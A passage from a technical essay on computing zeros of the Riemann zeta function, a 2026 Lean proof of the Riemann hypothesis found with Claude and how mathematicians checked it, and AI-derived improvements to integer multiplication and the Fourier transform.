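| 1979 | Brent | 81,000,001 | 35 million | Riemann–Siegel |
| 1986 | van de Lune, te Riele, Winter | 1,500,000,001 | 545 million | Riemann–Siegel |
| 2004 | Wedeniwski (ZetaGrid) | 900 billion | 2.4·10^11 | Riemann–Siegel |
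| 2004 | Gourdon, Demichel | 10 trillion | 2.4·10^12 | Odlyzko–Schönhage |
| 2021 | Platt, Trudgian | 12.4 trillion | 3.0·10^12 | a similar FFT method |

Gram actually computed 15 zeros, but proved only that the ten below height 50 were all on the line.

Turing first tried to build a machine out of gear wheels, with a £40 grant from the Royal Society, but the war interrupted the work. In 1950, hoping to find a zero off the critical line, he used the Manchester Mark 1, one of the first electronic stored-program computers. The machine had 25,600 bits of memory and broke down often. *Alan Turing and the Riemann Zeta Function* (Hejhal and Odlyzko, 2011) describes how it kept working from three one afternoon until eight the next morning. In those 17 hours it checked 1,054 zeros near height 25,000 and then slightly extended Titchmarsh's range.

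According to Hejhal and Odlyzko, progress over the next few decades came only from faster computers and longer runs. The 1986 record still used the Riemann–Siegel formula. The last 1.2 billion of its 1.5 billion zeros took about 900 hours on one large computer and 1,000 hours on another that ran the program seven times as fast.

ZetaGrid, a volunteer project that Sebastian Wedeniwski led in the early 2000s, ran on more than 10,000 computers in over 70 countries. Its software was based on the program from 1986. It is unclear how far the project got, because different versions of the same slides and a web page give figures from 200 billion to 900 billion zeros. Wedeniwski reported that the first 561 billion zeros took the equivalent of 2,304 years on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

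In 2004 Xavier Gourdon, with help from Patrick Demichel, checked 10 trillion zeros using the Odlyzko–Schönhage method. This took the equivalent of 525 days on a single 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. ZetaGrid's program would have checked about 5 billion zeros with the same amount of computing.

### Why the last record counts as a proof

Gourdon's result was never published in a journal, and nobody repeated the computation in full for many years. Helfgott noted in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* that mathematicians did not agree on the height up to which RH had been verified. The main doubt was about errors from floating-point rounding and from cutting off infinite sums. If the error in a value of Z is larger than the value itself, the sign may be wrong. Platt and Trudgian found it unclear how Gourdon and Wedeniwski had kept these errors from accumulating.

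A proof can use floating-point arithmetic if the error is bounded. Van de Lune and colleagues used it in 1986 after working out bounds on the error. Their slower, more accurate routine had an error of at most 2.1·10^−11, and it could determine the sign of Z at every Gram point.

Platt and Trudgian had the computer track errors using interval arithmetic, in which a program stores two numbers that are certain to have the true value between them. For example, it might store π as the interval from 3.14 to 3.15. The square of π then lies between 9.8596 and 9.9225, which becomes the interval from 9.85 to 9.93 when rounded outward to two decimals. The interval widens with each step but always contains the right answer. The program accepts a sign only if the whole interval is positive or negative. Platt and Trudgian used a variant from a software library called Arb, which stores a midpoint and a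 radius and takes about half the space.

The formulas also needed proven bounds on everything the program left out, so Platt adapted an FFT algorithm that Andrew Booker had developed for a larger family of functions, instead of using the Odlyzko–Schönhage method. The algorithm multiplies the zeta function by a bell-shaped curve, which makes everything outside a short range of heights negligible, and computes the Fourier transform of the result. An inverse FFT then gives the values across the whole range. The running time grows at the same rate as with Odlyzko–Schönhage, but the neglected parts are easier to bound rigorously.

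This certainty required much more computing time. For his 2017 computation, which reached height 3.06·10^10, Platt estimated that high-precision numbers made the program 50 to 100 times slower, and that intervals slowed it by up to another factor of four. That run located each of its 104 billion zeros to about 30 decimal places. In the larger run, Platt and Trudgian only counted sign changes. A list like the earlier one would have taken up about 160 terabytes, which they had nowhere to store.

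The program evaluated the function about 25 times per zero, compared with 1.2 times for Gourdon's. Those 25 evaluations separated all but 2.5 of every million zeros, so the program had to examine about 31 million zeros more closely.

The whole computation took 7.5 million core-hours, or about 860 core-years, on three clusters in Bristol and Australia. At two cents per core-hour, the price assumed earlier for a Goldbach check, that would cost $150,000. Per unit of height, Gourdon's program had been 725 times as fast on a processor of the same clock speed. A factor of about 21 comes from the number of evaluations per zero, and the remaining factor of about 35 comes mainly from the new computation's slower arithmetic.

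Platt and Trudgian found no exception, so Gourdon's answer was right. Like any computation, theirs depends on the hardware and software working properly, but counting the zeros exposes many faults that would go unnoticed in a Goldbach check. If a memory error gives Z the wrong sign at one point, this usually creates two false sign changes, and the program finds more zeros than there can be.

### Hardware and method since Turing

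We can compare all these computations by the number of terms they require in the Riemann–Siegel formula. Assuming one evaluation per zero, Turing's overnight run in 1950 took about 68,000 terms, and the 1986 record would need 9.3 trillion for all its zeros. ZetaGrid's 900 billion zeros would need about 1.2·10^17. From 1950 to 2004, the work doubled about every 16 months on average, the same rate that The Prime Pages inferred for the search for large primes. Hardware set the pace of this record as long as people used the Riemann–Siegel formula.

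Gourdon's range would have needed about 4.2·10^18 terms, roughly 60 trillion times as many as Turing's. Three factors account for this growth. The first is the gain from the FFT methods, measured against ZetaGrid's program at the same height, and the second is the increase in machine-hours over Turing's 17. The rest must come from faster processors and better code. The percentages are shares on a logarithmic scale.

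| Source of the growth | Gourdon, 2004 | Platt and Trudgian, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 95,000× (36%) | 146× (16%) |
| More machine time | 740× (21%) | 440,000× (41%) |
| Faster machines and code | 870,000× (43%) | 1.3 million× (44%) |

These are rough estimates. In the first row, the entire difference between programs by different people is attributed to the method, and Turing's program may have needed more than one evaluation per zero. But doubling his evaluation count would change the shares by only about one percentage point.

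The method contributed much less to Platt and Trudgian's gain in height because they used most of its advantage to make the computation rigorous. They went only 22% higher than Gourdon had sixteen years earlier, although they used about 600 times as much processor time. Height alone understates the progress they made.

The shares also depend on the starting point, because Turing already had the Riemann–Siegel formula. A comparison that starts with Gram includes both changes of method, which together account for about half of the growth up to 2004. Even before his own method had raised this record, Odlyzko judged that algorithms had been at least as important as the change from paper to electronic computers.

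As with Goldbach's conjecture, the limit could easily be higher. Hejhal and Odlyzko wrote in 2011 that more computing power alone could increase the number of zeros 10 or 100 times, if anyone had a strong enough reason. At the speed of Gourdon's program, a 64-core, 3 GHz server would need about a week to repeat the 2004 computation. But *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, still listed Platt's and Trudgian's height as the latest verification. A rigorous run to ten times that height would cost around $1.5 million at the same assumed price. The proof of RH in November 2026 removed the main reason to pay for one.

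### Far above the frontier

A program can evaluate Z in a short range at a great height, without starting from the bottom, and use Turing's method to show that it has found every zero in that range. Turing's 1,054 zeros near height 25,000 were the first such sample, well above height 1,540, up to which he had checked every zero. These samples don't raise the height up to which all zeros have been checked, because they leave out nearly all the zeros below them. Mathematicians wanted them mainly to study the spacing of the zeros, which changes slowly with height.

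Odlyzko (1987), in *On the Distribution of Spacings Between Zeros of the Zeta Function*, began with 100,000 zeros from number 10^12 onward. Later samples were larger and much higher:

- Odlyzko computed more than 175 million zeros near number 10^20 in the late 1980s, and 20 billion near number 10^23 in 1999 and 2000.
- Gourdon computed 2 billion near number 10^24 in 2004.
- Bober and Hiary checked more than 50,000 zeros in over 200 short ranges, the highest of them near number 10^36.

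Odlyzko's early samples were not fully rigorous, because the Cray's 64-bit numbers were too short to control the rounding errors at such heights.

The Odlyzko–Schönhage method has no advantage when only a few zeros are needed, and at Bober and Hiary's greatest height, 8.1·10^34, the Riemann–Siegel sum has about 10^17 terms. Ghaith Hiary found a faster way to compute a single value, which divides the sum into blocks of consecutive terms. Within a block, the angle t ln n is very close to a quadratic function of the term's position, so the algorithm can rewrite the block as a few sums of a standard type, which it evaluates quickly without adding up their terms one by one.

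The time for one value then grows like t^(1/3) instead of t^(1/2). At the greatest height, t^(1/3) is about 4·10^11, so the computation is faster by a factor of several hundred thousand, not counting the extra work of handling the blocks. Hiary also found a method with a slightly lower exponent, 4/13, but Bober and Hiary used the simpler one. Most of their computations finished within a few days on a cluster of 16 computers with eight cores each.

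They chose many of the ranges because they expected Z to be unusually large there. The largest value of Z they found was about 16,245, and the largest error they found in the formula for N(T) was 3.35. All the zeros they checked were on the critical line, at heights up to 10^22 times the frontier.

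## What happened to the zero computations when the Riemann hypothesis was proved?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a very large set of computer files on his website. The files contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Because of the proof, nobody needs to check another zero to learn whether it lies on the critical line.

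The files also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with coefficients that repeat in a fixed pattern. One example, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, lets mathematicians count separately the primes that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The name GRH often refers to much wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

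### The proof

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. It has about 17 million lines of code, almost none of them comments, spread across 175,187 files, and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A version in prose, drafted with Claude, was more than 250,000 pages long, and he decided not to publish it.

The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for equations over finite number systems, where a version of RH limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity m at every solution, just as (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so the number of solutions N satisfies N × m ≤ D. If D is 12 and m is 3, for example, there are at most four solutions. Increasing the multiplicity tightens the limit if the degree doesn't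 increase much.

Multiplicity depends on derivatives, so it has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift substitutes for one more order of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

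Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide to the argument for the zeta function. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) says that RH follows from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for the repeating coefficients of Dirichlet L-functions. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but did not yet prove the upper bound. It reduced the bound to thirteen hypotheses, for which readers still had to rely on the Lean code.

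Most of that code builds tools. Volunteers who analysed it found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, according to the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest includes large areas of mathematics that nobody had put into Lean before. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument seemed, on a first look, to use the full power of the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

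In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Alpöge's timeline of the work, which took 41 days. It starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a new form of Stepanov's argument, and ends with GRH on 16 November. Hardly anyone expected it. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2035 as the likely date for a proof, up from a date in the 2040s in July.

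Hardware also contributed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but was sure that both mattered.

### How others checked it

A Lean proof can mislead if the statement it proves is misleading, as Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture showed. For RH, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal statement before the proof, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They described it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

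Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answers all four:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of RH.
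- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement and not a redefined version.
- Lean's own checker and several others, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

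The joint statement covers RH and does not mention GRH. But Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT each checked all five main theorems, which are RH and four results about Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Checking this proof takes far less computing than checking zeros. After Sutherland compiled the code and exported the proof, the fastest checker accepted it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads. Compiling took 21 hours on a high-end machine. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed every check. Volunteers who had tried to shorten the original by deleting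 unused code could remove only about 8%.

According to Jay, the compact edition compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib. That is at most 24 core-hours to cover all heights, whereas Platt and Trudgian needed 7.5 million core-hours to reach height 3·10^12. The comparison leaves out the computing that Alpöge and Claude used to find the proof.

### A proof that explains little

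Several mathematicians objected that the proof doesn't help anyone understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the real object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of it.

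Persiflage disagrees with Conrad, arguing that having a proof and understanding it are now separate, and that discarding the proof would not help anyone understand it. This objection makes little difference to the zero computations. A theorem that assumes RH becomes unconditional whether or not anyone can explain the proof, although a clearer argument might lead to results beyond RH.

A second proposed proof, written entirely by a person, appeared on the same day. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's. Vakil wrote that Conrad had been studying it for months and that it looked good so far. About eight hours later, he added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

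The draft does not contain a complete proof. According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report of 25 November, readers found a key calculation that may be wrong and a deduction that doesn't hold. The part that should reach the final conclusion was only placeholder text. Masullo said the draft was not fit to circulate and he had planned to spend about a year correcting it. Conrad said a major revision was under way. According to Quanta Magazine, a proof Masullo had worked on several years earlier failed.

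### What nobody needs to compute any more

Besides giving evidence for RH, the checks of zeros had let mathematicians prove things about the primes. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), is close to a smooth function called the logarithmic integral, or li(x). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if RH is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x ÷ 8π.

For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(x) overestimates that count by about 130. In *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, plusbeauxjours calculates that the bound allows an error of 550.

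A check of the zeros up to height T could establish Schoenfeld's bound without assuming RH, but only for x up to roughly T². Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes. If each prime is weighted by its logarithm, a zero with real part β and height t adds a wave of size about x^β ÷ t, which is √x ÷ t on the critical line. A zero off the line might have a real part close to 1, but it would have to lie above T, so its wave could be at most about x ÷ T. That is no larger than √x as long as x is below T².

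Jan Büthe made this precise in 2016. Schoenfeld's bound holds for every x from 2,657 that satisfies

4.92 × √(x ÷ ln x) ≤ T.

With Platt and Trudgian's height, this covers x up to 2.17·10^25. In 2022 Daniel Johnston replaced the 4.92 with 9.06 ÷ ln ln x, about 2.2 for numbers of this size, and so reached 1.1·10^26 with the same zeros. Getting that far with Büthe's theorem would have meant raising the verified height to 6.7·10^12, which would have taken roughly another 1,000 core-years at the speed of Platt and Trudgian's program.

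Because x grows like T², ten times as much computing would have extended the range about a hundredfold. Now that the Riemann hypothesis is proved, Schoenfeld's bound holds for all x ≥ 2,657, so checking more zeros cannot extend the range further.

Zero computations also put bounds on the *de Bruijn–Newman constant*, Λ, which describes how narrowly RH holds if it is true. Take a function whose zeros are all real exactly when RH is true. A process similar to the spreading of heat gradually changes this function and moves its zeros toward the real line. Λ is the earliest time from which all the zeros stay real. The original function is at time 0, so RH is true exactly when Λ ≤ 0. Nicolaas de Bruijn proved in 1950 that Λ is at most 1/2. In 2018 Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao proved that Λ can't be negative, so if the process ran backward from time 0, however briefly, some zeros would not be real.

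| Upper bound on Λ | Who | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | de Bruijn | 1950 |
| 0.22 | Polymath 15, an online collaboration | 2019 |
| 0.2 | Platt and Trudgian | 2021 |
| 0.1787854 | Gomila | August 2026 |
| 0 | Alpöge and Claude | November 2026 |

Each of the upper bounds on Λ from 2019 to August 2026 combined a check of zeros up to some height with other computations that covered greater heights. The bound of 0.22 used Platt's earlier check. Platt and Trudgian checked zeros about a hundred times higher, which lowered the bound by only 0.02. Gomila (2026), in *A new ceiling for Λ*, added more than three million machine-checked interval calculations to an existing check. With this method, checking zeros to any finite height could not have lowered the bound to 0. The proof of RH did so three months later, and together with Rodgers and Tao's theorem it gives Λ = 0.

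A proof of GRH also makes the older proof of the odd Goldbach conjecture unconditional. That older proof needs a Goldbach check, which the record program could do in under an hour and a half on one core of the i3. If someone had proved GRH before 2013, Helfgott and Platt would not have needed their ladder of primes.

### What the zeros are still for

RH fixes the real part of every zero but does not determine their spacing. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery conjectured a formula for the distances between pairs of zeros, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognized it from random matrix theory, which physicists use to model atomic nuclei. Odlyzko computed his samples near zero number 10^20 largely to test this connection. Such samples also help in studying how large Z can get, and neither use requires computing every zero up to a greater height.

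RH also allows two zeros to coincide. Platt and Trudgian's count ruled this out up to their height, because they found as many sign changes as there are zeros, counted with multiplicity. A count to a greater height would therefore still establish something that doesn't follow from RH, though probably not enough to justify the computing time.

The heights of the zeros can also give exact information about the primes. Let ψ(x) be the natural logarithm of the smallest number that every whole number up to x divides. It jumps by ln p each time x passes a power of a prime p, so it records where the primes are. A formula from the 1890s gives

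ψ(x) ≈ x − ln 2π − one wave for each pair of zeros at heights t and −t,

and the tiny remaining error is a known function of x. For x = 100, the true value is 94.05. The formula gives 98.16 without any zeros, and the three lowest pairs bring it to 95.91. Adding more zeros brings it closer still.

Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko turned this idea into a method for computing π(x) exactly. In 2010 Büthe and three colleagues used such a method to count the primes below 10^24, but they had to assume RH. In 2012 Platt confirmed their count, 18,435,599,767,349,200,867,866, without that assumption. The proof of RH makes the earlier result unconditional too, but repeating the calculation still requires the heights of billions of zeros. This is not a strong reason to compute many more zeros, because a method that uses none had reached 10^29 by 2022.

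Mathematicians also used the heights to disprove a conjecture that had passed every direct check. It concerns a running total, M(x), over the whole numbers from 1 to x. A number adds 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and adds nothing if it is divisible by the square of a prime. Up to 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 add 1, and 2, 3, 5 and 7 subtract 1, so M(10) = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x for x greater than 1. A proof of his conjecture would also have proved RH.

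Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985, even though the numerical evidence for it looked strong. Between 200 and 10^14, M(x) never gets further from zero than 0.58 × √x, and by 2016 a complete check up to 10^16 had still found no counterexample.

Odlyzko and te Riele used the fact that M(x) ÷ √x is also a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros, and that the wave from a zero at height t depends on t × ln x. The sum can exceed 1 if enough of the large waves peak almost together. Trying values of x one by one would never have found such a place, so they used lattice reduction, a 1982 algorithm that can find a single number whose products with many given heights all land close to chosen points of a cycle. The values of ln x they found had about 65 digits. An error in t is multiplied by ln x, so they needed the heights to about 100 decimal places. They computed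 the first 2,000 zeros to that precision and proved that M(x) ÷ √x exceeds 1.06 for some x.

Odlyzko and te Riele's proof gives no specific counterexample. In 2024 Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen showed that one exists below about e^(1.96·10^19), a number with 8.5 quintillion digits. If the first counterexample is anywhere near that size, no direct check could reach it at any plausible rate of hardware growth. Odlyzko and te Riele needed only 2,000 zeros, fewer than twice as many as Turing had covered in 1950, but they had to compute them to far more decimal places and combine them with a new algorithm.

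The estimate li(x) is a similar cautionary example. It exceeds the true number of primes at every point checked, up to 10^19, but plusbeauxjours cites a proof that it falls below the true number near 1.4·10^316. Mathematicians also used the heights of low zeros to locate that region.

### Which of the other records a proof could replace

RH and GRH do not settle Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers. In the 1920s Hardy and Littlewood showed that GRH limits the number of exceptions up to X to not much more than √X. The Goldbach computation found no exceptions up to its record limit, where √X is 2 billion, so it still establishes something that the 2026 proof does not.

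A full proof of Goldbach's conjecture would make further checking unnecessary, but a proof only for sufficiently large numbers might encourage more of it. If the proof began at 10^20, people would have a reason to extend the record 25-fold to cover the remaining numbers. At the i3's speed, this would take about 8,800 core-years, or $1.5 million at two cents per core-hour, and somewhat more because the numbers would no longer fit in 64 bits. If the proof began at 10^50, no computer could check all the remaining numbers, and someone would first have to extend the proof to smaller ones.

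GRH gives a new way to prove that a general number n is prime, but it doesn't help the search for Mersenne primes. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that under GRH a composite n must fail a strengthened form of the PRP test for some starting number below 2 × (ln n)². For a 31-digit number, this means at most about 10,000 short tests. For M(136279841), it would mean up to 18 quadrillion tests, each taking a day on a fast GPU, whereas a single Lucas–Lehmer test is enough for a proof.

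A proof that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes would not give us a new one either. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes, but people still need computation to find one larger than the largest known. Even if someone proved that Mersenne primes occur at the rate the heuristic predicts, we would not know which exponents to test. A proof could end the search only by showing that there are finitely many Mersenne primes and putting a limit on the largest, which the heuristic makes very unlikely.

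A theorem could still shorten the search by excluding exponents in advance. The exponent must be prime, which already rules out all but about one in 19 of the numbers near 143 million. If someone found a rule that excluded half of the remaining exponents, GIMPS could search twice as fast.

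## Can each step be made cheaper? What AI found about multiplication in 2026

A theorem that excluded exponents would let GIMPS skip some tests entirely, while a faster way to multiply would speed up every test, because a test of M(p) consists almost entirely of squarings. Until October 2026, most experts believed they already knew the fastest possible method, apart from constant factors. AI systems then improved on it twice in two months, though so far only in theory.

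### From n² to n log n

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers need n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could do fundamentally better. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, proved him wrong within a week (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

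Karatsuba's trick replaces some multiplications with additions. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs the products 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. But the two middle products matter only through their sum, and

1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 21 − 3 − 8 = 10.

Three multiplications are therefore enough, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. A program can split longer numbers in half, split the halves again, and use three multiplications instead of four each time. For 1,234 × 5,678 it needs 9 small multiplications instead of 16. The number of multiplications grows like n^1.585, where 1.585 is log 3 ÷ log 2. For the 7,864,320 words of the record prime, Karatsuba's method would cut the 30 trillion multiplications in a squaring to about 85 billion, while the FFT needs only about a billion operations.

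In 1971, Volker Strassen and Arnold Schönhage, who later helped to invent the fast method for zeta zeros, used the FFT to multiply in about n log n log log n steps. The log log n factor arises because the coefficients in the FFT get longer as n grows, so the algorithm has to call itself to multiply them. Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps, according to David Harvey's university, UNSW (2019).

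Removing the factor log log n took almost half a century. In 2007 Martin Fürer replaced it with K^(log* n), where K is a constant and log* n is how many times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. For the record prime, n is 136,279,841 bits, and taking natural logarithms repeatedly gives 18.7, 2.9, 1.08 and 0.07, so log* n is 4. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Faster integer multiplication using plain vanilla FFT primes* (2016) lowered K to 4, assuming a conjecture about primes in arithmetic progressions. Three years later, their *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* removed the factor altogether, with a method that turns one multiplication into a collection of multidimensional Fourier transforms whose lengths are all powers of two.

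The last column of this table divides each running time by n log n for a number the size of the record prime, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

| Year | Who | Steps | Relative to n log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | School method | n² | 7.3 million |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 3,100 |
| 1971 | Schönhage, Strassen | n log n log log n | 2.9 |
| 2007 | Fürer | n log n × K^(log* n) | depends on K |
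| 2016 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n × 4^(log* n) | 256 |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | 1 |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | n (log n)^(1 − ε), ε = 2^−182 | 1, to 50 decimal places |

By this measure, the 2016 method is much slower than the 1971 method for any number a computer could hold. Computer scientists call such a method a *galactic algorithm*, meaning that it is faster only at sizes too large to occur in practice.

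GIMPS did not need any of the improvements made after 1971. Its coefficients fit in the fixed-length numbers that a processor multiplies in one instruction, so its programs don't need recursion and the factor log log n does not appear in their running time. Crandall and Fagin's weighted transform more than doubled the speed of a squaring but did not change how the running time grows with n.

In 2019, CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* noted that researchers still had to prove that no quicker method exists. Most researchers expected that someone would eventually prove it.

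### Slightly fewer than n log n steps

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, lists integer multiplication below n log n as number 109 and a similar result for the Fourier transform as number 130.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and that the release covered 372 of them. Each result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost the same, the whole effort cost $0.4 million to $4 million, not counting the training of the model. By comparison, Luke Durant's search for one prime cost about $2 million.

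The multiplication algorithm uses a Fourier transform, as GIMPS's programs do, but computes it differently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the method in his essay *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026). The transform's length is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5, so the program can arrange the 15 values in a 3-by-5 grid and do short transforms along the rows and then the columns. With k primes, the grid has k axes. An older method, Rader's algorithm, breaks each short transform into multiplications of single values and steps that combine values in pairs.

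The new algorithm does these pair steps along many axes at once. Together they form a *Walsh transform*, which replaces each pair a, b with a + b and a − b, one axis at a time. With two axes, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, −1, 7, −1 after the first round and 10, −2, −4, 0 after the second. A Walsh transform on k axes has 2^k values and normally takes k rounds. A faster Walsh transform would speed up the Fourier transform and therefore multiplication.

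The algorithm saves work by doing a huge number of Walsh transforms together. While two of them are partly finished, a few additions and subtractions can swap their data, so that each transform skips a round. With only two transforms, lining up the data for the swap takes as many rounds as the swap saves. A large enough network of transforms saves very slightly more rounds than it adds. The algorithm then applies the same network to the smaller transforms inside it, and so on.

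Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote two weeks after the release that the result was plausible, although he had not checked most of the details. After two weeks of very hard work with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, he understood a small part of the paper, while Claude could answer detailed questions about all of it within minutes. Harvey said that a Lean proof would greatly increase his confidence, but at the time he knew of none for the multiplication result.

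The exponent ε in the first version was 2^−182, or about 1.6·10^−55. For a number the size of the record prime, this would save about 5·10^−55 of the work. A full test takes on the order of 10^17 operations, so this would save far less than one operation over all the tests GIMPS has ever run.

Harvey nevertheless called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". Fürer's 2007 advance had gained less than a factor of log log n, and (log n)^ε eventually outgrows log log n for any positive ε. But even if ε were 0.003, the gain would not overtake log log n until log n itself had more than 1,100 digits, whereas log n is about 19 for the record prime.

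### The race to raise the exponent

People soon began to improve ε, many of them using AI agents. They coordinated much of the work through a GitHub repository called integer-mult-bounds, where anyone could submit a better construction. A leaderboard called Big O Speedrun tracks the best results and marks each one as claimed, verified by a person or verified in Lean.

Much of the early work trimmed the circuit, or network of operations, because a smaller circuit gives a larger ε. On 14 October, *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) reported a computer search that removed 377,890 of a circuit's 177 million wires, raising ε from 0.00004124 to 0.00004131.

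New designs brought far larger gains. By 22 October, *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, by 1337isnot1337, had combined two earlier tricks to reach 0.003. Its improvement of 0.000041 over an earlier submission was about as large as the whole exponent that Dağlı and colleagues had reported eight days before. In sixteen days, ε had grown by a factor of about 10^52.

These values for integer multiplication assume that OpenAI's original framework is correct. Contributors also produced Lean proofs for the Fourier transform alone. In November, Yao and Liu (2026) proved a saving of 0.0030201659 in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex throughout.

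The circuit they used carries out Walsh transforms on between 4 and 145 axes, and every 10,928 of these transforms have 239,886 axes in total. It does this with a larger number of component transforms, on 1 to 72 axes each, which have 239,134 axes in total. An ordinary Walsh transform takes one round per axis, so the circuit saves only about 0.3% of the work.

The algorithm can make a similar saving again inside each component. If a transform on r axes costs r^t per value, the saving continues at every level as long as

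Σ r^t over the components < Σ r^t over the jobs.

With t = 1, the sums are the two totals above. Lowering t makes small transforms count for more, and the sums become equal when t is about 1 − 0.00302. The number of axes grows roughly in proportion to log n, so this t becomes the power of log n in the operation count for the whole Fourier transform.

This design can hardly be improved further. Yao and Liu raised the saving by 6 billionths, and the point where the two sums are equal is less than a ten-billionth above their new value.

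The proof also requires every component to be smaller than every job, and the basic circuit doesn't meet this condition. Yao and Liu meet it by combining the circuit with itself 11,640 times. The smallest job in the combined circuit has at least 21^11,640 axes, a number with 15,391 digits. By comparison, the transform for the record prime has about as many values as a Walsh transform on 23 axes.

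### Half the logarithm

On 7 October, Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that OpenAI's first result for the Fourier transform had "absolutely no practical value, for now". Its ε was only 10^−13, but he suggested that the improvement might grow. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible method takes about n√(log n) operations, an ε of about one half.

Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains what the proof covers. It concerns linear circuits, the classical model for computations like the Fourier transform. Each gate in such a circuit takes two values that are already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The cost is the number of gates, and for N values the FFT has about N log N of them. The proof gives two bounds:

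- Every linear circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least c × N√(log N) gates, for some constant c.
- For any δ > 0, however small, circuits exist with about N(log N)^(1/2 + δ) gates.

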